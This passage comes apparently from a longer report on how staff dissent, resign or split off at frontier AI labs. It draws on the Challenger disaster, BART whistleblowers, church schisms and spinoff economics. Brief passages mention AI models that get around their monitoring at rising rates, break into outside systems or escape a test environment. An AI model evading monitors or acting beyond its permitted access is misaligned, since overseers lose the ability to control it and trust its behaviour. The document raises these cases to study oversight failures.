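In the letter, staff also appealed to OpenAI's mission, complaining that the directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was at least arguable under the charter, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity and not to the company. Both groups could honestly say they were defending the mission, but the directors were loyal to a purpose that might outlive OpenAI, whereas most of the staff seem to have thought the mission depended on OpenAI surviving.

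Hirschman's theory treats voice as a way to correct decline and assumes that people roughly agree on what decline is, so it has difficulty with the OpenAI case. The executives who complained thought Altman's leadership was the problem, while the staff thought the board was. The theory helps explain why the staff won and three of the four directors who had fired Altman lost their seats, but it can't be used to judge whether OpenAI was better off as a result.

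The 700 signatures also don't establish that 700 employees agreed with the letter. Once nearly everyone had signed, an employee who hadn't was conspicuous and might soon have been working under a reinstated Altman, so staying silent was no longer a safe choice worth 10. The best evidence that people could sign without sharing the letter's view of events is that Sutskever signed it days after voting to fire Altman. He publicly regretted his part in the firing, so he may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to save the company once the plan had failed. Anyone who privately agreed with the board had learned that it couldn't protect its supporters, which probably weakened voice on that side for some time.

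### The public resignations of 2026

Most of the people who resigned in 2026 left individually, and their departures allow a rough test of Hirschman's fear that exit weakens voice. An exit weakens voice if the person who left did much of the arguing and nobody takes over, but it strengthens voice if colleagues become more willing to speak or managers take them more seriously.

In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a farewell letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that he hoped to study poetry. He didn't identify a decision that Anthropic should reverse, so there wasn't much for colleagues to endorse or managers to fix. Anthropic lost a senior person responsible for safety and learned little from his leaving. Of the year's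 resignations, this one looks most like the loss Hirschman described, although Sharma's team continued and someone else there may argue just as well.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week and was much more specific. She was an economist who had worked on how the company built and priced its models, and she left as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay in The New York Times, she argued that people confide in the chatbot and that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what they say. She also proposed other ways to fund ChatGPT and oversee its use of people's data. This is close to the last option in the table, since she addressed outsiders about a decision the company could still change.

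But OpenAI also lost an employee who understood that decision unusually well. If colleagues who agreed with her became bolder, they did so privately, so the effect on voice inside OpenAI is unknown. Her essay probably did more to inform the public debate about advertising than to help anyone still at the company.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 had a more visible effect. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no competitor would be as responsible. *An Anthropic researcher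 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Coxon thought the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

Coxon's career follows Hirschman's account of competition quite closely. He moved from one lab to another, found neither responsible, and left the industry. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff stay because someone worse might otherwise win, which is reasoning Hirschman would also recognize. It weakens their voice, because managers who know that worried employees see the company as the world's best hope can assume those employees will stay whatever it does. The resignation of someone who heard the same argument every day makes that assumption less safe, and so may add some weight to the complaints of people who remain.

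Coxon also gave up money by leaving when he did. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. He could easily have waited, so giving up the money is decent evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

Two colleagues who stayed then supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". As Nolan notes, other researchers had resigned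 with similar warnings, but this time important staff endorsed the warning while keeping their jobs.

This is the clearest case of exit strengthening voice, and it resembles East Germany in 1989 more than the Nigerian railways. Coxon gave his colleagues an occasion to speak and a statement to agree with. But Hubinger and Marks are senior safety researchers who may have been saying similar things inside the company for years, in which case the resignation mainly gave them a larger audience. Nobody knows what more junior employees did either, and their behavior would be a better test because they have more to lose.

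The theory also predicted that people who care about safety would stay longer at Anthropic, because they have no better lab to go to. Some evidence supports this. Nolan writes that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes, most of which former staff had aimed at OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks also criticized the company and stayed, as Hirschman would expect of loyal members. But Anthropic is younger than OpenAI and was smaller for most of this period, so fewer people could resign from it. Its staff may also have been happier.

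Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story from two days after the resignation, reported that 100 million people had seen the posts. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. The news also reaches legislators and customers, whose pressure could make managers listen more to internal critics, though views alone don't change a training schedule.

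In paddo's account, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. To paddo, this shows that the disagreement was never about the facts. That seems right, and it means that agreeing about the danger doesn't settle what the company should do. Hirschman's story about Vietnam suggests a darker reading, in which a company grows so used to hearing that its product might kill everyone that the warning becomes routine. An employee whose chief executive already agrees with her has little left to argue, and may find it harder to tell whether her warnings have any effect.

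Changed decisions distinguish influence from routine. Amodei called for a slower pace of development that same month, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model. If Coxon's resignation contributed to either, it accomplished more than most internal complaints do. But employees across the industry had petitioned for a slowdown in July, and Anthropic had already paused some training after its models broke into outside systems. Given these other pressures, the public record can't show how much difference his resignation made.

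New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees in October. People who have left are well placed to explain why they gave up on arguing from inside, but they can't say whether the remaining staff argued more or less afterward. Finding out would require comparing how often those staff objected to a release or a training run, and how often managers changed their plans as a result, in the months before and after a colleague resigned. A lab could do this with its own internal messages, though employees who knew about the study might choose their words more carefully.

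## Organized dissent in science-heavy firms

An employee who speaks up needs someone to listen, and usually some colleagues to join her. Researchers have studied cases of this at a railway and a space agency, and have interviewed people who work on AI ethics. Managers often heard the warning without silencing anyone, then followed the usual procedure and carried on.

### What counts as principled dissent

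In a 1986 essay, the management scholar Jill Graham described principled dissent as an effort by workers to protest or change a policy or practice because they conscientiously object to it. For example, an engineer at an AI lab might ask the company to cancel a police contract because she thinks the company's model will help jail innocent people.

An employee who complains that her manager promoted a friend over her has a grievance. The communication researcher Jeffrey Kassing calls this personal-advantage dissent, and the textbook chapter *Organizational Dissent* gives low pay and undesirable shifts as typical subjects. If she and a colleague disagree about whether a test exaggerates how often a model lies, they have an ordinary technical dispute. Neither thinks the other is doing anything wrong, and a better experiment could settle it.

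James and Plumb, in *Whistleblowing*, define whistleblowing as disclosing misconduct or danger that one has learned about at work, whether to one's employer or to outsiders such as regulators and journalists. Motive doesn't matter, so an employee who tells the state's attorney general that her lab hid a dangerous test result is a whistleblower even if she is acting out of spite. An engineer who opposes a contract with the police isn't a whistleblower if everybody already knows about the contract, because he hasn't disclosed anything.

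A technical disagreement can turn into principled dissent when an engineer believes her managers are putting people at risk by ignoring the answer to the technical question. Graham thought whether she then acts depends on how serious she thinks the problem is, whether she feels responsible for dealing with it, and whether she thinks she can achieve anything.

### Three engineers at BART

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was built to run trains around San Francisco at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. Holger Hjortsvang, a BART systems engineer, had spent ten months with the contractor's computer group and doubted that the control system would work. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* recounts that Hjortsvang wrote his superiors five memos, the earliest in April 1969, and got no significant response. In one he predicted that a fault would stop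 a train every three and a half hours. His colleague Max Blankenzee got vague answers and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, couldn't get his managers to act on sloppy installation and testing.

Late in 1971 the three engineers went in confidence to Daniel Helix, one of BART's twelve directors. Hjortsvang told the journalist Friedlander that this was a last attempt to get management's attention, and that he had thought the worst outcome would be Helix going public. Helix did go public, but the board backed management by a large majority, and in March 1972 BART fired the engineers without giving written reasons.

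Seven months later, and three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. According to Unger's encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, a short circuit had corrupted a speed command, so the train sped up when it should have slowed down. Several independent studies then confirmed the engineers' main criticisms.

Anderson, Perrucci, Schendel and Trachtman (1980) analyzed a single whistleblowing case in the book *Divided Loyalties* and in a shorter article. A passage from the article, reproduced in *Illustrative Example, Examples*, describes how people learn to become whistleblowers. They begin with "normal dissent", meaning complaints through internal channels, and managers' reactions influence whether they take those complaints outside the organization. If this is right, managers who ignore internal complaints make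 leaks more likely.

One case can't show how often this happens, and problems that a manager fixes after the first memo don't become case studies. The accounts of BART also reflect their writers' sympathies. Unger thought the Purdue book mainly presented management's point of view. Unger firmly supported the engineers and worked from documents without interviewing the participants.

The engineers could call on an organized profession, which AI safety researchers mostly lack. Bruder was a licensed engineer, and he phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers before the board met. Members of the society investigated and supported the three. Several of its officers, including the president who had first asked for the investigation, then accused the local chapter of unethical conduct, because the code of ethics discouraged engineers from criticizing each other. The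 society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but the society dropped the matter within the year, apparently because members who worked for BART's contractors objected.

A second body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit in January 1975, urging the court to treat firing an engineer for protecting the public as a breach of contract. BART soon offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000. The engineers had sued for $885,000, but they accepted because they were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they weren't behind Helix's intervention. Their careers took one to two years to recover. Professional support helped them, but it came slowly and didn't save their jobs.

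### How NASA absorbed its engineers' warnings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the night before that it was too cold to launch. The official investigation blamed managers who had put the schedule ahead of safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to write about misconduct at NASA before the Challenger disaster, but changed her mind after reading the original records in the National Archives. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), a summary of her book on the disaster, she reports that the engineers who protested the night before the launch had assessed the boosters in earlier years and repeatedly recommended flying with damaged seals. NASA's managers had followed every rule for deciding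 on a launch.

Vaughan called what happened the "normalization of deviance". The engineers hadn't expected any damage to the O-rings. When they found some, they analyzed it, concluded that a second ring would back up the first, and accepted it. That decision became the precedent for accepting somewhat worse damage. When flights had no damage, the engineers thought their repairs had worked. An unusually bad case in January 1985 followed three freezing nights, which nobody expected to happen again. By the middle of that year, every flight had erosion, and engineers thought this showed they understood the problem, because they had predicted it.

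The engineers wrote down their concerns, and the formal review classified each one as an acceptable risk, so nobody had to suppress a warning. In Graham's terms, the review kept lowering the engineers' estimate of how serious the problem was. They also needed numbers to justify a halt. A hunch did not count as evidence, and the schedule left no time for the tests that might have produced data.

On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places discussed it by telephone. The Thiokol engineers recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, as it had been for the coldest launch so far. But they had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data weakened their case, including signs of trouble at 75°F. NASA managers angrily attacked the analysis. Thiokol's group left the call to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation. Nobody spoke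 when NASA asked whether anyone had more to say.

The engineers didn't know they had potential allies. People at the other sites thought the launch was about to be canceled, and NASA's senior decision maker on the call was already making a list of people to phone to stop it.

Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch is convincing about the years before it, but a little generous about the final night. Managers did overrule the engineers, and she herself describes intimidation. She would reply that managers who knew they were taking an unsafe risk could have waited for the warmer afternoon launch window. That is decent evidence that they believed the launch was safe, but it doesn't show that the engineers felt free to disagree.

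In 2003 a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven also died. Vaughan worked on the investigation, and in her chapter of *NASA Cultures* she notes that engineers had left a trail of worried memos about the O-rings but no such trail about the foam, because NASA had classified foam damage as a maintenance matter from the start. Managers therefore can't treat a lack of dissent as evidence that a system is safe.

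Something similar could happen at an AI lab. Suppose a model tries to get around its monitoring in 1 of every 1,000 tests, and the safety team accepts this because a second monitor would catch it. The next model does it 3 times in 1,000, and the one after that 6 times. The team compares each model with the previous one, so no single increase looks alarming, even though the rate has risen sixfold. One reason OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests. Comparing a model with its predecessor will catch a sudden decline but could easily miss a gradual one.

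In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the conditions behind the Challenger disaster and others are common in the technology industry, including constant rush and "no bad news" cultures. They recommend rewarding "curmudgeons", people who criticize everything. They also dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI as a distraction, which puts them at odds with many dissenters inside frontier labs, though their advice about curmudgeons would still be useful to those dissenters.

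### What people who work on AI report

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. The interviewees said that engineers and product managers were mostly friendly and happy to help, but that they themselves lacked authority and resources because the leadership hadn't committed to the work.

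Ali and colleagues found three obstacles to ethics work. Companies organized power around product launches, so a recommendation that might delay a launch was likely to be ignored. They also rewarded people for measurable results, and it is hard to measure a harm that didn't happen. And they reorganized teams so often that ethics workers kept losing the colleagues they had persuaded. This left a gap between policy, practice and outcome, and a company could publish principles and hire people to apply them without much changing. Individual workers had to try to close this gap through persuasion and took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups.

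Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study probably missed some of the people with the most to say. Participants worked at companies with at least about 6,000 staff, so the study describes large technology companies better than it describes young AI labs.

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked a wider range of software engineers what worried them, without first supplying a list of principles. The 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees raised concerns ranging from bugs to military uses, and some questioned whether their industry should exist. Engineers usually had little trouble recognizing a problem, but even fairly powerful ones often couldn't do anything about it, because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs or because their employers rewarded other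 things. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers needed collective power more than further training in ethics.

The results of a larger survey were less bleak. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 123 software practitioners said there were ethical issues in the software they worked on. About 61% of them felt that their opinions on these issues were valued, and only a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people who feel able to intervene may not change any decisions.

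In their 2022 chapter, *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan studied a decade of collective protests to learn how employees justify having a say. Some argue that the technology affects them, as a content moderator might after months of looking at violent images. Others argue that they should have some control over what they make, or that they know the system best. Frontier researchers can most easily make the last two arguments, and executives probably find the argument from knowledge hardest to dismiss, since they hired these researchers for what they know.

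### From private doubt to joint action

These studies used different methods in different industries, but they agree fairly well that managers are more likely to listen to dissenters who have numbers and whose requests don't delay a launch. This puts people worried about a new kind of risk at a disadvantage, because the evidence is weakest when a warning would be most useful. Thiokol's engineers, for example, were asked to show that a launch was dangerous. A lab could partly correct for this disadvantage by asking its staff to show that a model is safe, instead of asking critics to show that it is dangerous.

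Being valuable may not protect a dissenter. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982), in *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, surveyed people who had filed complaints of job discrimination. Organizations were more likely to retaliate against those they valued for their age, experience or education. Perhaps employers feel more threatened by a complaint that others will take seriously. But these people had complained about their own treatment, and probably few of them had the kind of job offers that AI researchers get.

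Many employees with concerns never complain. In a survey described in *"Uninvolved" Professionals and Technical Disasters*, two in five engineers said they would rather not get involved when they noticed dubious conduct that could endanger the public. Some of them may have assumed that no one else was concerned. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, found that respondents regularly underestimated how many of their peers shared their ethical concerns. It also found that most students with concerns about a company would apply to it anyway, so employers may have more potential dissenters than they realize.

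Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 engineers oppose a launch, and each will sign a letter against it if she expects at least 40 colleagues to sign too. If each of them guesses that only 20 colleagues agree with her, nobody signs. If an anonymous poll then reveals the true number, all 60 sign, even though none of them has changed her mind about the launch.

Joint action seems to need a way for people to discover that they agree. At BART, Hjortsvang and Blankenzee worked together, and Bruder had reached the same view in another department. Frequent reorganizations make such discoveries harder. They are easier in a lab where everyone argues in open chat channels, so its executives should expect to receive more letters and to learn about problems sooner.

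### What speaking up risks at an AI lab

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle to dissent because labs have good reasons for it. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment, for example, could help someone misuse the model. A critic who includes such details may be fired, but without them her warning sounds vague. Her colleagues know enough of the background to judge a vague warning, but journalists and legislators usually don't.

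In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, counted the agreements among several scandals that had damaged trust in OpenAI. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The threat could have deterred criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out, since the company would have had no reason to take shares from people who stayed silent.

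Dismissal is the most obvious risk. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for what it called a leak. He said the document in question was harmless and that the company had also been unhappy about a security memo he had sent to the board. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. As at BART, an employee bypassed his managers to contact the directors and later lost his job, but here the two sides disagree about whether the first caused the second.

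Employees face less of these risks while their skills are scarce. Lazzaro notes that Jan Leike went from OpenAI to a nearly identical job at Anthropic within weeks. The BART engineers had no such option, and Blankenzee said that BART had discouraged other employers from hiring him. In AI, a competitor may want to hire a dismissed critic partly because of what she said.

The labs also tolerate a lot of public argument. According to Curi, their largely freewheeling policies let researchers post about the AI race, celebrate successes and insult competitors. Posting openly helps dissenters, because a critical post looks less like rebellion when everyone posts all the time. It also lets people see who agrees with them. But executives can tolerate opinions while being strict about documents, so an employee used to speaking freely may misjudge the limit.

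The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbid frontier developers from punishing or gagging certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it.

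The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models might not qualify. It protects covered employees when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate, but not when they go to a newspaper. Other California law protects employees in general who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

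### Three collective letters

Google employees set the pattern for collective protest in AI in 2018, when they opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyze drone video. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), workers first leaked information about the project, then signed an open letter after the press reported it. The leak informed the public and also other employees, many of whom had never heard of Maven because the company was so large.

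| | Project Maven letter, 2018 | "Right to Warn", 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | About 4,000 Google employees | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies |
| Addressed to | Google's chief executive | AI companies | The US government |
| Request | Leave the project and never build technology for war | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | Support an international effort on tools to pace AI development deliberately |

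About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out AI weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, by which time many of the employees who had won it had presumably left, so fewer were there to defend it.

Google responded very differently than it had to the Maven protest in April 2024, when it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The Nimbus protesters occupied offices instead of signing a letter, there were far fewer of them, and Google had been cutting jobs. Any of these could explain the difference, but the contrast is a reason not to treat Maven as typical of how technology companies respond to protest.

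The "Right to Warn" letter came a few weeks after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Its signers wanted companies to give up such agreements, let employees contact the board and regulators anonymously, and accept public disclosure when other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is better evidence of how risky they thought signing was than the text of the letter. A year later, California's law gave employees part of what the signers had asked for, though its drafters had other reasons to include whistleblower provisions.

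By 2026 more than 1,100 people were willing to sign "Pacing the Frontier." The number reflects the industry's growth as well as bolder staff. The request was also safer than the one Google's employees made in 2018, when they asked their own company to give up a contract that its competitors were free to take. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to help with a measure that would apply to every lab, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace two months later. Employees who want roughly what their chief executive wants are hardly dissenting, so the petition is better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of what they would risk to act on it.

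### Did researchers change OpenAI's politics?

Curi's report of October 2, 2026, contains the strongest public claim that staff pressure works at a frontier lab. Greg Brockman canceled a second $25 million donation to a political group. Employees said they had also helped bring about policy changes, including support for a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, for an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic had also complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

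People in Washington noticed but disagreed about what it meant. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official called the company an incredible partner and pointed to an agreement it had just signed with the president. The first comment is weak evidence of the researchers' influence, because someone annoyed by OpenAI's new positions has a reason to blame its staff.

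OpenAI said it has plenty of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions" is how fast its technology is advancing. Other people Curi spoke to gave further explanations. Each explanation predicts different evidence in the company's internal records.

| Explanation | Who gave it | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from staff | Researchers and other employees | Executives changed position soon after objections, on the points employees had raised |
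| Advancing technology | OpenAI's spokesperson | The change followed test results or security incidents |
| Political backlash | Sources close to the companies | The change followed polls or talks with legislators |
| Keeping researchers | An OpenAI investor | Executives discussed who might leave |

These explanations can all be partly true. A security incident may alarm researchers, who then press executives already nervous about voters. In that case, the spokesperson and the employees are describing different parts of the same process. The investor's explanation also describes staff influence, the silent kind in Clark, Golder and Golder's model, which requires no organized group.

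Without the records, outsiders could compare companies. Voters' hostility to AI and the bills in state legislatures affected every lab, but some labs had much more outspoken staff than others. If only those labs changed their positions, that would support the employees' account but not prove it, because a company that hires outspoken researchers may have had more cautious leaders to begin with. The best evidence would be a decision where staff wanted one thing and customers, legislators and investors all wanted another. Supporting an auditing bill at the last moment is ambiguous evidence, since Curi also reports that companies expected some regulation and wanted to shape it.

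OpenAI fired three employees the day before Curi's report appeared, saying that they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. A lab that handles dangerous capabilities needs that trust, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings. Its explanation would be much harder to believe if it turned out that OpenAI had kept employees who mishandled similar information but had never criticized the company.

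## When a group leaves together and founds a rival

When one researcher resigns over a disagreement, her employer can usually replace her. A group that leaves together keeps its working relationships and much of its know-how, and if it can raise enough money, it can try to show that it was right. Anthropic began this way and now competes with OpenAI, the company its founders left.

Most factions never leave to found a rival. To find out why some do, sociologists have studied churches and protest movements, which split fairly often, and economists have studied employees who leave a company to compete with it.

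### How a congregation splits

In *The formation of breakaway organizations*, Dyck and Starke (1999) analyzed interviews from 11 church congregations that had lost a group of members to a new congregation. They concluded that a split has six stages and that a particular kind of event moves people from each stage to the next. The last column of the table is an invented example from an AI lab.

| Stage | Event that starts it | Example |
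|---|---|---|
| Relative harmony | | Researchers argue about experiments but agree on what the lab is for |
| Idea development | Someone introduces a conflicting idea | A few of them decide that every model needs six months of testing |
| Change | The idea gains legitimacy | The research director lets them try it on one model |
| Resistance | Alarm | The sales team learns that the model will miss a customer's deadline |
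| Intense conflict | Views polarize | At a staff meeting, an executive calls the testers saboteurs |
| Exit | Justification | The lab cuts the test short, and the testers conclude that leaving is the right thing to do |

The fight in this example starts only after the idea has won some official support. Until then it is just talk, so the sales team has no reason to worry. Managers who approve a trial to keep a few dissidents happy may alarm everyone else.

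Dyck and Starke also studied three organizations that avoided a split. In these, a harmonizing event occurred instead of a polarizing one, and the conflict ended in "dissonant harmony", in which people still disagree but stay together. In the example, the chief executive might use the same meeting to admit that the testers and the sales team both have a point, shorten the test to three months, and explain who will decide next time.

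Schenck (2016), in *Seminary PL30*, summarizes a nearly identical scheme by Bob Whitesel, a writer on church management, who advises leaders to go slowly and expect resistance. Schenck adds that leaders should hear complaints and make decisions at separate times, and that a group's departure is sometimes best for everyone.

The model is more useful for describing a split than for predicting one. It is based on 14 organizations, and the researchers knew how each dispute had ended. If the testers in the example had stayed, the executive's insult might have been remembered as an unpleasant meeting rather than a polarizing event. In a fairer test, observers would classify events as they happen and then wait to see who leaves.

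*Should we stay or should we go?* explains more precisely what alarms people, using data from officials of the Church of England who opposed the ordination of women. In its model, people start to think of leaving when a new rule seems to change something so central to the group that they no longer recognize it as the one they joined. They are more likely to want to leave if they also feel that they can't voice their dissent and that the group no longer holds together. The study measured intentions to leave, which many people never act on.

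### Doctrine or reorganization?

In an earlier article, *Upheavals in Congregations* (1996), Dyck and Starke studied 11 congregational splits and found that disputes over governance were a primary cause, along with disputes over doctrine. Churches themselves usually explain their splits in terms of belief.

Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, had far more data. They collected the histories of 178 denominations, which are national bodies that link local congregations, from the Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian/Reformed families. These denominations went through 68 schisms in a century. Using 8,125 usable observations, each covering one denomination in one year, they estimated how a denomination's size, recent history and other characteristics affected its chance of splitting in a given year.

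They expected most schisms to be reactions to consolidation, meaning attempts by national leaders to merge denominations, build new central bodies or impose a policy on everyone. Their best example is the Methodists. Northern and southern Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784, and from 1816 they had a compromise that let some church officials own slaves where state law prevented freeing them. In 1844 the national conference tried to remove a southern bishop who had become a slaveholder by inheritance and marriage, and two years later the southerners formed their own church. A sixty-year-old disagreement can't explain why the split came just after the conference tried to enforce a national position.

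The statistics partly support this. One year after a founding or merger, a denomination's rate of schism was about five times as high as one year after a schism. The difference faded within 15 to 20 years, perhaps because people who had resented the new arrangement were retiring. Larger denominations also split more often, and doubling the membership raised the rate by an estimated 35%. Wars, immigration and business failures had no detectable effect.

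Doctrine predicted splits less well. The four families split at similar rates, and every breakaway group stayed in its family, so Methodists who left remained Methodists. But denominations in the main liberal federation of churches split at a rate about 70% lower than the others, other things equal. Sutton and Chaves think this is because liberal churches tolerate more disagreement. If so, a church's beliefs about dissent affected its chance of splitting more than the beliefs that distinguished Baptists from Lutherans did.

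The study can't show that doctrine was unimportant, because nobody measured how much the members of each denomination disagreed about it from year to year. The evidence on mergers is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. When Sutton and Chaves estimated the effect of mergers separately, the risk of schism seemed to fall just after a merger and rise later, but the estimates were too uncertain to mean much. They then grouped mergers with foundings. The firmest result is therefore about new organizations, and most AI labs are new.

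A group of AI researchers that leaves also loses access to the company's computers and needs investors almost immediately, whereas a congregation that leaves its denomination keeps its members and their donations, and sometimes its building.

### Pressure and money from outside

Many researchers had blamed factions on poor management of internal conflict. In 1997, Deborah Balser compared four social movement organizations and argued that outside pressures can also divide a group. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* lists the four pressures Balser identified: changing political opportunities, attempts by the authorities to control the movement, the supply of outside resources, and relations with other organizations.

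Allies in government can divide a movement by making moderation more rewarding. In the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, moderates lobbied politely so that elected officials would keep listening, while radicals broke into secure areas and poured their own blood on weapons. Officials' support could widen this gap even if they didn't intend a split. A large defense contract could divide an AI lab in the same way.

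Growth can be just as divisive. Established peace groups helped set up Mobilization for Survival in 1977 to coordinate American protest against nuclear weapons. Local activists who cared more about nuclear power stations joined, became the majority and changed the coalition's aims. The older groups' views hadn't changed, but they were now outnumbered. Early employees of a lab that hires hundreds of product engineers in a year may feel outnumbered too.

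The two literatures differ on whether money makes splits more likely. Kretschmer reports that movements split more when they are popular and well funded, because dissidents can easily find support for a new group and have less reason to settle their differences. Sutton and Chaves expected no such effect in religious schisms, which mostly rearrange existing congregations, and found none. AI labs are closer to Kretschmer's movements because their dissidents need new money, so splits should be more common when investors are eager.

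### When is a disagreement worth a new company?

In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009), the economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson offer an explanation for such departures that doesn't require anyone to be greedy or disloyal. They start from histories of the car, semiconductor and laser industries. Eight employees left William Shockley's semiconductor company in 1957 over a technical disagreement and a conflict with management, and founded Fairchild. People then left Fairchild to found 24 more companies, including Intel. In the laser industry, a manager at Spectra-Physics saw more promise in a miniature version of one laser than his employer did. He left with an engineer, and their company, Uniphase, succeeded with hand-held scanners.

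In a simplified case, two researchers at an AI lab have seen the same experimental results. One gives the lab's current strategy a 70% chance of being right. The other gives it 30%, and gives the remaining 70% to an alternative that the lab has rejected. If the right strategy is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, the second researcher values the current strategy at 30 and the alternative at 70. She gains 10 by leaving if founding a company costs 30, but she would lose 10 if it costs 50, so in that case she stays. Her colleague, who values the current strategy at 70 and the alternative at 30, thinks she would lose 40 by leaving, plus the cost of founding the company.

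In the model, strategy is like the setting on a dial. One setting is best, but nobody knows which, and the firm's value falls with the square of the distance between its setting and the best one. Each manager keeps receiving evidence and honestly tells the others what he concludes. The firm adopts an average of their views, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager leaves as soon as the loss he expects from the firm using its setting instead of his reaches the cost of founding a firm.

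According to a well-known result in economics, honest people who keep sharing their conclusions should eventually agree. Klepper and Thompson allow for lasting disagreement by assuming that in some firms one manager has better information and knows it, while the others treat his evidence like anyone else's. They also assume that the weights stay fixed unless something like a takeover changes them, and that managers ignore both the value of waiting for more evidence and the harm a new rival might do to the old firm.

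In this model, influence matters as well as belief. Suppose a researcher wants the dial at 10, all her colleagues want it at 2, and founding a company costs 30.

| Her influence | Firm's setting | Gap from her view | Loss she expects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 16 | Stays |
| 25% | 4 | 6 | 36 | Leaves |
| None | 2 | 8 | 64 | Leaves |

She believes the same thing in every row. If an outsider asked why she left, she would talk about strategy, but her power to influence it had changed.

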